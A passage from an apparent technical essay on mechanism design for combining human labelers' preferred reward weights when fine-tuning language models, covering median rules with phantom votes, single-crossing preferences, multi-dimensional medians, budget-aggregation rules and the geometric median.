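These rules are strategyproof because the argument for the plain median also works when some of the votes never change. It is harder to prove that no other rules are. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) gives a proof that also explains where the phantoms come from. Suppose a strategyproof rule returns 0.4 when one labeler reports 0.2. If that labeler reports 0 instead, the result has to stay at 0.4. If it fell, some labeler with a true best point of 0.2 would gain by reporting 0. If it rose, a labeler with a true best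 point of 0 would gain by reporting 0.2. So we can move every report below the result to 0 and every report above it to 1 without changing the result. The rule is therefore determined by its results when every labeler votes 0 or 1. If it treats labelers alike, only the number of 1s matters, and $\alpha_k$ is the result when k labelers vote 1 and the rest vote 0.

The designer can therefore choose the phantoms by deciding, for each k, what λ should be if k labelers want only safety to count and the others want only help to count. With three labelers, there are two such decisions. The table shows how different choices change the result when the reports are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7.

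| Phantoms | Result | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.3 | Takes the plain median |
| 1 and 1 | 0.7 | Takes the highest weight on safety that anyone wants |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | Keeps a default of 0.5 unless all labelers are on the same side of it |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/3 | Stays closer to the mean |

Putting every phantom at 0.5 makes 0.5 a very strong default. With 101 labelers and 100 phantoms at 0.5, a single labeler who wants 0.5 or more can stop the other 100 from moving the result below 0.5. A designer can weaken the default by moving some phantoms to 0 and 1. With 20 phantoms at 0.5, 40 at 0 and 40 at 1, it takes 61 of the 101 labelers to move the result below 0.5, and 61 to move it above. If all the phantoms are at 0 or 1, the result is a percentile of the reports. With 25 at 0 and 75 at 1, it is the 76th-lowest report, so about three quarters of the labelers want a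 weight no higher than the one they get.

A designer who needs a firm limit on the weight has to give up efficiency. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) sets out the version of Moulin's theorem without the efficiency condition, which has N + 1 phantoms instead of N − 1. The lowest and highest phantoms then act as a floor and a ceiling. A floor of 0.4 on the safety weight would raise the example's result from 0.3 to 0.4. The result would also be 0.4 if all three labelers wanted 0.2, so the rule wouldn't be unanimous.

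Weymark also shows that the theorem holds when only some values of λ are available, for example when the designer can train only five models, with λ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Labelers should then report their favorite among the five. If they can report any λ and the designer rounds the median to the nearest available value, a labeler may gain by misreporting. Suppose the median report comes from a labeler whose ideal λ is 0.36 but who prefers 0.5 to 0.25. An honest report would be rounded down to 0.25, so the labeler could gain by reporting 0.4, which rounds up to 0.5.

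Novikov describes a general result that when all labelers play their best responses to the mean, the outcome equals the median with evenly spaced phantoms. The last row of the table uses this median. If the designer uses the mean instead, strategic labelers 1 and 2 report 0 and labeler 3 reports 1. The result is 1/3, and none of them can do better by changing their report. A designer with strategic labelers can therefore use the median directly and get from honest reports the same result that the mean would give only after the labelers had worked out how to lie.

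Jennings and colleagues call this rule the linear median and prove it is the only strategyproof rule that is also proportional, meaning that when everyone votes 0 or 1, the result is the share who voted 1. If 60 labelers want λ = 0 and 40 want λ = 1, the plain median is 0 and the linear median is 0.4. They also examine changes in panel size. If each phantom $\alpha_k$ depends only on the fraction k/N, as it does in the linear median, two panels that reach the same result separately still reach it when merged. Under the linear median, a labeler also never gains by abstaining.

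All these rules use only each labeler's preferred weight. Ignoring how strongly labelers feel keeps them from gaining by exaggerating, but it can also lower welfare.

### When linear rewards guarantee a single peak

If labelers want the chosen λ to be close to their own, their preferences are single-peaked by definition. The case is harder if they care about the trained policy, because the policy can change with λ in complicated ways. But with a linear reward, the way the policy is trained makes their preferences single-peaked, as long as they judge the policy by the same kind of objective that training maximizes.

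For any policy, let H be its average help and D its average safety minus its average help. The expected reward at weight λ is then H + λD. Let K be the training penalty, such as a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the original model. Training at weight λ picks the policy that maximizes

$$H + \lambda D - K.$$

Write H(λ), D(λ) and K(λ) for the values at the policy that training picks.

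The derivation starts by showing that D(λ) never falls as λ rises. Take two weights λ < λ′. Each policy is the best one at its own weight, so

$$H(\lambda)+\lambda D(\lambda)-K(\lambda)\;\ge\; H(\lambda')+\lambda D(\lambda')-K(\lambda'),$$

$$H(\lambda')+\lambda' D(\lambda')-K(\lambda')\;\ge\; H(\lambda)+\lambda' D(\lambda)-K(\lambda).$$

Adding these and canceling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

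$$(\lambda'-\lambda)\,\bigl(D(\lambda')-D(\lambda)\bigr)\ge 0.$$

Since λ′ is larger than λ, D(λ′) is at least D(λ).

Now take a labeler whose own weight is $\lambda_i$ and who values the trained policy at $V_i(\lambda)=H(\lambda)+\lambda_i D(\lambda)-K(\lambda)$. Suppose λ is already at or above $\lambda_i$ and the designer raises it further to λ′. The labeler's loss is

$$V_i(\lambda)-V_i(\lambda') = \underbrace{\bigl[H(\lambda)+\lambda D(\lambda)-K(\lambda)\bigr]-\bigl[H(\lambda')+\lambda D(\lambda')-K(\lambda')\bigr]}_{\ge 0} + \underbrace{(\lambda-\lambda_i)\bigl(D(\lambda')-D(\lambda)\bigr)}_{\ge 0}.$$

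The first part can't be negative because training at λ picked the best policy for λ, and the second can't be negative because D never falls. So the labeler never gains as λ moves up from $\lambda_i$. The same argument works below $\lambda_i$. The preference is therefore single-peaked at $\lambda_i$, and the median of the labelers' own weights is strategyproof.

The derivation holds for any penalty, or none, and for any set of available policies. With a KL penalty, each λ has only one best policy, so the labeler is strictly worse off whenever moving λ further from $\lambda_i$ changes the policy. The derivation assumes that training finds the best policy, which real training only approximates.

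It also assumes that labelers disagree only about λ. Suppose one of them also cares about brevity, and the model is brief when λ is near 0 or 1 and wordy in between. That labeler's preferences over λ could have two peaks, and the labeler might then gain by misreporting their preferred λ under the median rule.

### Labelers who ignore the training penalty

The weakest assumption is that labelers include K, the term for drift from the original model, when they value a policy. A designer has reasons to keep the model close to the original, but people who only read its replies may not care about drift for its own sake. If so, they value the policy at $H(\lambda)+\lambda_i D(\lambda)$, and the training weight they like best is usually not their own weight $\lambda_i$.

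The table shows how labeler 2 from the example, whose own weight is 0.3, values the policies trained at four weights. The policies choose between two responses to one prompt, one with help 1 and safety 0 and the other with help 0 and safety 1. The original model gives each response half the time, and the penalty is 0.5 times the KL divergence.

| Training weight λ | Chance of the safe response | Value counting the penalty | Value ignoring the penalty |
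|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.488 | 0.652 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 0.531 | 0.607 |
| 0.3 | 31% | 0.539 | 0.576 |
| 0.7 | 69% | 0.387 | 0.424 |

Labeler 2 prefers λ = 0.3 if they count the penalty. If they ignore it, they prefer λ = 0, because the penalty makes the model give the safe response more often than they want. Labeler 2 is the median labeler, so if they report 0.3, λ is set to 0.3. If they report 0 instead, the median moves to labeler 1's 0.2, which raises labeler 2's value without the penalty from 0.576 to 0.607.

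In general, such a labeler wants to move λ in whichever direction takes the policy further from the original model. $H+\lambda_i D-K$ peaks at $\lambda_i$, so a small change in λ from there leaves it almost unchanged. If the change raises K, it must therefore raise $H+\lambda_i D$ by about the same amount.

A lie to the median never raises $H+\lambda_i D-K$, so the gain in $H+\lambda_i D$ can't exceed the rise in the penalty $K$. In the example, the gain is 0.031 and the penalty rises by 0.039. The rule is therefore close to strategyproof if the penalty is small everywhere or hardly changes over the range of $\lambda$ that a labeler can reach.

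A designer could instead ask each labeler which training weight they prefer and use the median answer. In the two-response example, labelers who ignore the penalty would answer 0, 0 and 1, so the median would be 0. They would have no reason to lie, but the model would end up further from the original than if it had been trained on any one labeler's own weight.

However, asking labelers for their favorite training weights doesn't guarantee single-peaked preferences. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has a helpful reply and a safe one. On the first prompt, the safe reply gives up 0.2 of help for 0.8 of safety. On the second, it gives up 0.8 of help for 0.2 of safety. The original model gives the safe reply about 0.25% of the time on the first prompt and 98% of the time on the second. The penalty is 0.1 times the KL divergence. As λ rises from 0, the safe reply becomes common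 on the second prompt, where a labeler with weight 0.5 prefers the helpful reply, before it becomes common on the first, where they prefer the safe one. Compared with a model that always gives the helpful reply, this labeler values the policies trained at λ = 0, 0.6 and 1 at −0.003, −0.114 and −0.018, so they prefer both ends to the middle.

The median of favorites can still be strategyproof here, because the labelers' preferences have another useful structure. Raising the training weight from λ to λ′ changes labeler i's value by

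$$H(\lambda')-H(\lambda)+\lambda_i\,\bigl(D(\lambda')-D(\lambda)\bigr).$$

D never falls, so this change is at least as large for labelers with larger $\lambda_i$. If one labeler prefers the higher training weight, so does everyone who puts more weight on safety, apart from possible ties. Preferences with this pattern are called single-crossing. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) explains that the median remains strategyproof for such preferences if each labeler must submit a preference that fits the pattern. In practice, the designer should accept only training weights that are the favorite of some possible labeler.

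The same restriction applies to phantoms. Elkind and colleagues report a theorem by Alejandro Saporiti that covers the largest possible single-crossing domains. On such a domain, a unanimous rule that treats labelers alike is strategyproof exactly when it is a median with phantoms, each at some possible labeler's favorite. In the two-prompt example, every possible favorite is 0 or 1, so phantoms at 0.6 would reward lying. Suppose there are two such phantoms and the other two labelers report 1. If the labeler with weight 0.5 honestly reports 0, the result is 0.6, which they like least of the three values. By reporting 1 instead, they get a result of 1, which they like much better.

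### Labelers who know more than others

The plain median gives a well-informed labeler no more weight than a careless one. Hao and Duan (2026) make this criticism in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, which considers a platform that repeatedly fine-tunes a language model on crowd feedback. The prompts are questions with correct answers, such as whether a road is congested. Each worker reports a probability that one of two responses is better. The platform combines the reports, trains on the result, and later learns the correct answer.

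They say the median leads workers to report truthfully, but prove that it performs badly over time. They measure this by regret, the rule's total squared error minus that of the worker who turns out to be most accurate. Under the median, regret can grow in proportion to the number of questions. Suppose every answer is 0 or 1, and one of three workers always reports it correctly while the other two always report 0.5. The median is then always 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 on each question. After 1,000 questions, its total error is 250 and the best worker's is zero, so the regret is 250.

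Giving accurate workers more influence can bring back the incentive to lie. Hao and Duan show this for two common methods. One estimates reliability from how well workers agree, so workers can gain influence by siding with the majority. The other reduces each worker's influence exponentially as their squared error grows, and a confident worker can gain by exaggerating.

Their own method multiplies a worker's weight by 1 minus a small constant times the squared error. A worker who believes an answer is 70% likely expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1, so the honest report loses less weight on average. The authors prove that regret then grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions. With three workers and 1,000 questions, their bound on regret is about 70.

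This method doesn't solve the problem of choosing λ. In Hao and Duan's model, workers want to maximize their own influence or pay and don't care what the platform concludes, but the labelers who disagree about λ care about the outcome. The method also needs a correct answer to check reports against, and no later observation will reveal the true balance between helpfulness and safety.

A designer who already has good reason to trust some labelers more can give them extra votes. If labeler 3's report counts three times in the example, the median of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 is 0.7. The rule is still strategyproof as long as the designer fixes the weights before seeing any reports. Jennings and colleagues extend Moulin's approach to people with different weights, and *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) does the same for experts who report probabilities. Weymark describes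 the most general strategyproof rules for unequal labelers, which need a separate number for every subset of labelers. For 20 labelers, that is more than a million numbers, so most designers will want simple weights.

Labelers may disagree about λ partly because they disagree about facts. Two labelers may care equally about harm but differ on how often a risky reply leads to it. The designer can ask about the facts separately, score those answers once the outcomes are known, and use the median only for the remaining disagreement about values.

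## Combining opinions on several reward weights

Labelers often disagree about more than one weight. If they disagree about d of them, each labeler's ideal reward parameter is a point in d-dimensional space, and we can suppose that each labeler prefers outcomes closer to that point. Distance between parameters is a doubtful measure of what people want from a trained policy, since θ and 2θ train the same policy if there is no drift penalty. The assumption makes more sense for a panel whose members care about the weights themselves.

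The simplest rule is the coordinate-wise median, which takes a separate median for each weight. If three labelers' ideal weights on brevity and politeness are (0.2, 0.9), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.4), the result is (0.3, 0.4), which is not any labeler's ideal. Whether a labeler can gain by lying depends on how we measure the distance between the result and their ideal weights.

### A separate median for each weight

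Preferences are separable if each weight has a best value that doesn't depend on the other weights. If they are also single-peaked in each weight when the others stay fixed, the coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for an odd number of labelers. As with a single weight, a lie can only leave each median where it was or move it away from the labeler's ideal value. Restoring the honest medians one at a time moves each changed weight back towards that ideal value while the others stay fixed. No step makes the labeler worse off, so the honest outcome is at least as good for them as the one the lie produced.

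Labelers can disagree about how much each weight matters. One may care ten times as much about brevity as about politeness, and another the reverse.

Border and Jordan proved in 1983 that there are essentially no other strategyproof rules when preferences are separable and quadratic, such as those given by the loss (x − 0.3)² + 4(y − 0.4)² for a labeler whose ideal is (0.3, 0.4). Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi explain in *Voting on multiple issues* (2019) that every strategyproof rule for these preferences splits into one-dimensional strategyproof rules, one for each weight and each with its own phantom votes. In 1993, Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti proved a similar result for a larger class of preferences, in which a labeler prefers y to z whenever every weight in y is between the labeler's ideal value and the value in z.

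The 1993 result gives a stronger guarantee that medians are strategyproof, because it covers a larger domain, with more people who might gain by lying. The case against looking for other rules is stronger in the 1983 result, which shows that even labelers with simple quadratic preferences can manipulate all of them.

Preferences that are not single-peaked in one dimension can still meet the 1993 condition in two dimensions. *Mechanism Design for Connecting Regions Under Disruptions* (2026) proves that the agents in its problem have such preferences, and uses this result to characterize every strategyproof rule that treats the agents alike.

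### When the weights interact

When two features overlap, as "caution" and "avoiding speculation" do, a labeler who can't stop one weight from being too high may want the other to be lower to compensate.

Take a labeler whose ideal is (0, 0) and whose utility is

$$-(x^2 + y^2 + 1.6\,xy).$$

If x is fixed at 1, this labeler's best y is −0.8. Suppose the other two labelers report (1, −1) and (1, 1). The median of x is then 1 whatever this labeler reports, but this labeler can set the median of y anywhere from −1 to 1. Honestly reporting y as 0 gives the outcome (1, 0) and a utility of −1. Reporting y as −0.8 gives (1, −0.8) and a utility of −0.36.

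Apart from the interaction, this preference is ordinary. It is continuous and convex, and utility falls steadily along every straight line away from the ideal. Zhou's *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods* (1991) showed that continuity and convexity alone don't prevent a dictatorship. The designer also needs a reason to believe that labelers judge each weight independently.

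If the weights interact in the same way for every labeler, the designer can vote on different quantities. The utility above equals

$$-\bigl(0.9\,(x+y)^2 + 0.1\,(x-y)^2\bigr),$$

so it is separable in the sum and the difference of the weights. In the example, the three sums are 0, 0 and 2, and the three differences are 0, 2 and 0. Both medians are 0, and our labeler gets (0, 0) by being honest. This stops working when the weights interact differently for different labelers, because there may be no pair of quantities that suits them all.

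The designer could also restrict the choice in advance to a line, such as all the mixtures of two candidate reward parameters. Barberà and Jackson, in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions*, study strictly convex preferences with a best point and note that in one dimension these are the single-peaked preferences. So if each labeler reported their favorite point on the line, choosing the median would be strategyproof, even for labelers whose weights interact.

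### Euclidean distance and the choice of axes

If labelers care only about the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from their ideal, every direction counts equally, so their preferences are separable along any set of perpendicular axes. The designer can therefore rotate the axes before taking medians, and the rule is still strategyproof.

Kim and Roush proved in 1984 that with two weights, every strategyproof rule that is continuous and treats labelers alike takes a median along each axis of the labelers' reports and a set of fixed "phantom" points. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, give the number of phantom points when the number of labelers, N, is odd. A continuous rule has N + 1 and a unanimous one has N − 1. An efficient rule has none, as Peters, van der Stel and Storcken proved in 1992, so its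 designer can choose only the axes.

The choice of axes can matter a lot. Suppose three labelers' ideals are (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the medians of x and y separately gives (0, 0). The medians of x + y and x − y are 1 and −1, which gives (0, 1) instead. This lowers the total distance from the labelers' ideals from 5 to about 4.47 but raises the total squared distance from 9 to 10. Which axes are better therefore depends on how quickly people's dissatisfaction grows with distance.

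Gershkov and colleagues use squared distance and assume a very large number of voters. The best outcome is then the mean of the voters' ideals. Choosing the mean isn't strategyproof, so good axes for median voting are those that bring the outcome close to it. In one of their examples, each voter's two ideal values are independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The distribution has a long upper tail, so the median of each value is only 0.69. Voting on the sum and the difference, instead of on each value separately, moves the outcome from (0.69, 0.69) to about (0.84, 0.84). The difference is symmetric, so its median equals its mean, and the sum is less skewed than either value alone.

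They prove that some rotation improves on the original axes whenever the two ideal values are independent and, for each weight, the median differs from the mean and lies between it and the most common value. Without such conditions, rotating can make the result worse. If each ideal value is 0, 0.45 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the median for each weight is 0.45, very close to the mean of 0.435. The sum has a mean of 0.87 but a median of 1, so voting on the sum and the difference is worse than voting on each weight separately.

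Whichever axes are used, the average squared distance is at most twice the smallest possible. If the two ideal values are independent draws from the same log-concave distribution, such as the normal or the exponential, voting on the sum and the difference achieves at least 88% of the best possible welfare.

The designer must fix the axes before seeing any reports, because otherwise labelers could lie to influence them. Rotating the axes is also unsafe if labelers care more about one weight than another. A labeler with a loss of x² + 9y² has separable preferences on the original axes but not on the sum and the difference. If all labelers give the features the same relative importance, the designer can rescale the features first and then rotate.

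In reward learning, the choice of features determines the axes. Replacing two features with their sum and difference leaves the set of possible linear rewards unchanged but can change the coordinate-wise median. When features have clear meanings, such as brevity, labelers at least know what they are voting on. A language model's internal features usually have no natural axes, so the median could depend on an arbitrary detail of how the designer computed them.

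### Three or more weights

With two weights, x and y, and Euclidean distance, the coordinate-wise median of an odd number of ideals is always efficient. If it weren't, every labeler would want to move away from it in the same direction. If that direction were up and to the right, every labeler would want a higher x or a higher y than the median. But a majority wants an x no higher than the median, and a majority wants a y no higher than the median. Two majorities always share a member, and that labeler wants neither a higher x nor a higher y, so the labelers can't all want to move that way. The same argument works for every other direction.

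Taking the median of each weight separately can give a result that every labeler likes less than some alternative, because no labeler has to be in the majority on every weight. Suppose three labelers' ideal weights are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three want 0 for each weight, so the median is (0, 0, 0), which is at distance 1 from everyone's ideal. The point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is at distance 0.82 from each ideal, so all three labelers prefer it. A reward with every weight at 0 also scores all responses equally, so training on it with a penalty for drifting from the original model would leave that model unchanged.

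No choice of phantoms fixes this. Nehring and Puppe, in *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Voting Rules*, report that Kim and Roush proved an impossibility for Euclidean preferences in three or more dimensions, and that Peters and colleagues later generalized it. Border and Jordan showed that for separable quadratic preferences in more than two dimensions, only dictatorships are both strategyproof and efficient. They also claimed this for two dimensions, but Nehring and Puppe point out that the two-dimensional claim is wrong.

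The example also shows that groups can gain by lying together. If all three labelers report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), those become the combined weights, and all three are better off than if they had reported truthfully. With a single weight, no group can gain this way.

The measure of distance determines how bad (0, 0, 0) is. Under ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences on each weight, (0, 0, 0) is at distance 1 from each ideal and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is at distance 4/3, so everyone prefers (0, 0, 0), the coordinate-wise median. This median always minimizes the total ℓ1 distance, so it is efficient in any number of dimensions for labelers who judge outcomes by ℓ1 distance.

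### Weights that must sum to one

If the weights are shares of a fixed total, (0, 0, 0) isn't a permitted outcome, and rescaling can't fix it because all three weights are zero. The designer could take medians for two of the features and give the third whatever is left, but in this example the third would get the entire total, whichever feature the designer left for last.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues found a better repair in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019), which studies how citizens might divide a public budget. Their rules use N + 1 phantom votes that all start at 0 and rise towards 1. For each feature, each rule takes the median of the N reports and the phantoms. The medians rise as the phantoms rise, and the rule stops when the medians sum to one.

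Freeman and colleagues prove that labelers who judge outcomes by ℓ1 distance can't gain by lying, even though their reports influence where the phantoms stop. Suppose a labeler lies and the phantoms at first stay where they stopped under honest reports. The lie can only move medians away from the labeler's ideal values, say by 0.3 in total. The phantoms must then shift until the medians sum to one again. The sum is off by at most 0.3, and the shift moves all the medians in the same direction, so it moves them by at most 0.3 in total. Even if all of this movement is towards the labeler's ideal, it only cancels the distance added by the lie.

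The designer still has to decide how the phantoms rise. The "independent markets" rule spaces them evenly at 0, t, 2t, ..., Nt and increases t until the medians sum to one. With our three labelers, t stops at 1/3 and the result is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This rule is proportional, so if six labelers want only the first feature to count, three want only the second and one wants only the third, the result is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

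If the phantoms instead rise from 0 to 1 one at a time, the rule minimizes the total ℓ1 distance, and the same ten labelers get (1, 0, 0). Freeman and colleagues prove that this is the only moving-phantom rule that is efficient for every number of features, so any proportional moving-phantom rule is sometimes inefficient. For example, under independent markets, two labelers who want (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2) get (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), though both would prefer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

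In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) constructed strategyproof rules for this problem that are not moving phantoms but also treat labelers alike and features alike. They proved that the known limits on how close moving phantoms can come to a fair split in the worst case apply to every continuous strategyproof rule that treats labelers and features this way.

All of this depends on ℓ1 distance. Suppose labeler 1's ideal is (0, 0.4, 0.6), and labelers 2 and 3 report (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The independent markets mechanism gives the following.

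| Labeler 1's report | Outcome | ℓ1 distance from ideal | Euclidean distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.4, 0.6), honest | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| (0, 0.3, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.8 | 0.51 |

The lie spreads the same total error more evenly. That makes no difference under ℓ1 distance, but it benefits a labeler who minds one large error more than two small ones. I expect many people have this preference about reward weights, so a designer should ask labelers about it before relying on this rule.

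### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total Euclidean distance from the reports. It doesn't depend on the choice of axes. It is a weighted average of the reports, so its reward weights sum to one if those in each report do. For the reports (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

The geometric median is the point where the outcome settles if each labeler pulls it towards their report with a force of 1. A labeler gains nothing by exaggerating in the same direction, because the force stays the same, but can gain by changing the direction of the pull. With two weights and an odd number of labelers, the 1992 theorem implies that the geometric median isn't strategyproof, because it is efficient and treats labelers alike but isn't a coordinate-wise median.

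In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) measured how far the geometric median falls short of strategyproofness. They compared how far the outcome is from a labeler's preferred weights when the labeler is honest and when the labeler tells the most advantageous lie. In a simple example with three labelers, the honest distance is up to about 1.15 times the distance after lying. They also proved that this ratio can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

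The incentive to misreport is strongest when the other reports lie almost along a line. The outcome then moves easily along the line but hardly at all across it, so a labeler whose ideal is off to one side can do better by submitting a report that pulls more nearly along the line. If many people do this, the reports flatten further and the incentive grows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that this could become a vicious cycle in which labelers ignore everything except the most polarized question.

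For large panels, they proved a more encouraging result. It assumes that the other reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution over at least five weights. With enough labelers, the ratio is then very likely to stay below a limit that depends on how lopsided the distribution is. Let Λ compare the direction in which the outcome is hardest to move with the one in which it is easiest, as the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the average distance. The limit works out as

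$$\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}}.$$

This is 1 when opinions spread equally in all directions, so a voter gains almost nothing by lying. It rises to 1.25 when Λ is 4 and about 5 when Λ is 100. In a simulation with 500,000 reports on two weights, strategic voters with 1% of the voting power also gained more when the distribution was more stretched in one direction.

These ratios can overstate the problem, because one labeler among thousands can usually move the outcome only a tiny distance. Lying can cut the distance between the outcome and the labeler's ideal by a large factor only if the two were already very close, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that large gains require an ideal in a very precise position. If the ideal is far from the outcome, lying reduces the distance by a negligible fraction.

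They also propose rescaling the space of reward weights to reduce each labeler's influence in directions where opinions are polarized. With the right rescaling, the rule becomes strategyproof in the limit for labelers who share priorities. But they leave open how to find this rescaling and whether it always exists.

The alternative is to accept a worse outcome in return for an exact guarantee. Goel and Hann-Caruthers worked out the price for two weights and an odd number of labelers. The coordinate-wise median's total distance from the ideals is at most

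$$\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\sqrt{N^2+1}}{N+1}$$

times that of the geometric median. This is 1.12 for three labelers and approaches 1.41 as N grows. The ideals (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) are a worst case for three. No other deterministic, strategyproof rule that treats labelers alike has a better worst case. For d weights, Goel and Hann-Caruthers cite an upper bound of √d by Reshef Meir, which is much less reassuring with a hundred features.

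I think the geometric median is better for a large panel whose opinions are spread fairly evenly, and the coordinate-wise median is better for a small or polarized one.

### Which domains work in general

Lines and grids are special cases of a more general structure. Nehring and Puppe, in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part I*, start from a finite list of outcomes, which could be the reward models a designer can train. They describe each outcome by yes-or-no properties, such as "the weight on brevity is at least 0.5". An outcome is between two others if it has every property those two share. A labeler has single-peaked preferences in this general sense if they prefer outcome y to outcome z whenever y is between z and their favorite.

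If the domain contains enough of these preferences, every strategyproof rule that is onto decides each property by a separate vote that depends only on labelers' favorites. But the winning properties may contradict one another. Suppose there are three outcomes, x, y and z, labelers may rank them in any order, and three labelers each have a different favorite. Then "not x", "not y" and "not z" each win by two votes to one, but no outcome has all three properties.

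Majority votes on the properties never conflict if the outcomes form a median space, which means that for any three outcomes, some outcome lies between each pair. On a line it is the middle one, and on a grid it is the coordinate-wise median. Branching trees are also median spaces, but six outcomes in a ring are not. Nehring and Puppe prove that a strategyproof, nondictatorial rule that is neutral between outcomes exists if and only if the outcomes form a median space.

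A designer who accepts a rule that favors some outcomes over others has more strategyproof rules to choose from. Suppose three optional features can each be on or off, but the model can't run all three at once. If three labelers each want a different pair, every feature gets a majority. The designer can instead require more than two thirds of labelers to support a feature before switching it on. Each labeler supports at most two features, so the three can't all pass. *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part II* (Nehring and Puppe, 2005) gives this rule, in geometric form, as an example of a strategyproof rule outside median spaces.

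Efficiency is harder to achieve. Nehring and Puppe prove that on these domains, a strategyproof rule can be efficient only if it is almost a dictatorship or the outcomes form a median space of at most two dimensions. The problem with three weights therefore also arises with distances other than Euclidean distance.

Aswal, Chatterji and Sen's framework also shows that the moving-phantom repair for weights that sum to one depends on assuming ℓ1 preferences. Suppose instead that labelers divide a fixed total among three features in steps of 0.1, and each labeler values a division by adding up a separate concave function of each share. The possible divisions form a triangular grid. A labeler may have any division as their favorite and any neighboring division as their second choice, so neighbors are linked in the framework's sense. Starting from one small triangle, we can add the other divisions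 one at a time so that each is linked to at least two already included. Every strategyproof, unanimous rule is therefore a dictatorship. Moving phantoms avoid this result because, under ℓ1 distance, all the neighbors of a labeler's ideal division are equally far from it, so no labeler has a strict second choice.

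## Linear rewards when labelers care about the trained policy

Labelers who care about the trained policy may prefer a learned parameter that is farther from their own. For example, suppose a labeler has θ = (1, 0.5) and the model can set each of two features anywhere from −1 to 1. Training on (3, 0.1) sets both features to 1, which is the labeler's favorite policy, even though (3, 0.1) is 2.04 away from θ. The parameter (0.9, −0.1) is only 0.61 away, but training on it sets the second feature to −1, which is worse for the labeler.

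A labeler's value depends only on the policy's feature occupancy, so whether they can gain by lying depends on which occupancies the model can achieve. For now, we assume there is no penalty for drifting from the original model.

### Features that vary independently

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the achievable occupancies fill a box whose sides are parallel to the feature axes, so the model can set each feature to any value in its range regardless of the values of the others.

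This is a strong assumption for a real model. With a single prompt, the model needs a response at every corner of the box, such as one that is as brief and polite as possible and another that is as brief and rude as possible. With 15 features there are 32,768 corners. With many prompts, the achievable set is a weighted sum of the sets for the individual prompts, which is a box only if each of those sets is a box, though some sides may have zero length. If thorough answers have to be long on even one prompt, the assumption fails for a designer who uses thoroughness and brevity as features.

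Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that chooses between two given responses to each query. They show that the achievable set is then a zonotope, a sum of line segments, one for each query. This zonotope is an upright box only if the two responses in every query differ in just one feature.

A slanted box works if the designer knows the directions of its edges. The designer can then describe each policy by its position along each edge. Suppose one edge points in the direction (0.5, 1), so that moving along it to raise the second feature by 1 also raises the first by 0.5. A labeler with θ = (1, −0.3) dislikes the second feature but gains 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 from this move, so the designer should count them as supporting it.

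### A majority vote on each feature

Suppose the achievable occupancies are all z with $\ell_j \le z_j \le u_j$ for each feature j. The value of a policy under parameter θ is

$$\theta_1 z_1 + \theta_2 z_2 + \dots + \theta_d z_d,$$

and on a box we can maximize each term separately. The best policy sets feature j to $u_j$ if $\theta_j$ is positive and to $\ell_j$ if it is negative. The size of $\theta_j$ makes no difference.

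If the designer trains on the coordinate-wise median of an odd number of reported parameters, the median for feature j is positive exactly when more than half of the labelers report a positive weight. Training on the median therefore amounts to a majority vote on each feature, with labelers voting for more or less of it.

A labeler whose true weight on feature j is positive wants $u_j$. If the other labelers split evenly, this labeler decides the vote, and an honest report gives $u_j$. Otherwise, one side already has a majority of all N labelers, and this labeler's report changes nothing. The same argument works for a negative weight, and a labeler with a weight of zero doesn't care about the result. The labeler's value is a sum over features, and no lie can raise any term, so no lie can raise the total. If a median is exactly zero, the rule stays strategyproof as long as the designer has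 fixed in advance which end of the range to choose.

The proof places no restriction on labelers' parameters. It relies only on linear rewards and a box-shaped achievable set, which together make every labeler's preferences separable, with a best point at a corner. The designer could also replace the majority with another threshold, such as two thirds, as with phantom votes on a single weight.

An example on the box [−1, 1]² shows how taking the median differs from maximizing the sum of reported values. Three labelers have parameters (1, 0.5), (1, −0.6) and (−5, 0.5).

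| Rule and reports | Feature occupancy | Value to labeler 1 | Value to labeler 2 | Value to labeler 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, all honest | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | −1.6 | 5.5 |
| Sum, labeler 1 reports (5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.4 | −4.5 |
| Median, all honest | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.4 | −4.5 |

If every labeler reports honestly, the parameters sum to (−3, 0.4), so labeler 3's strong dislike of the first feature determines the outcome. Labeler 1 can reverse that outcome by claiming a weight of 5.

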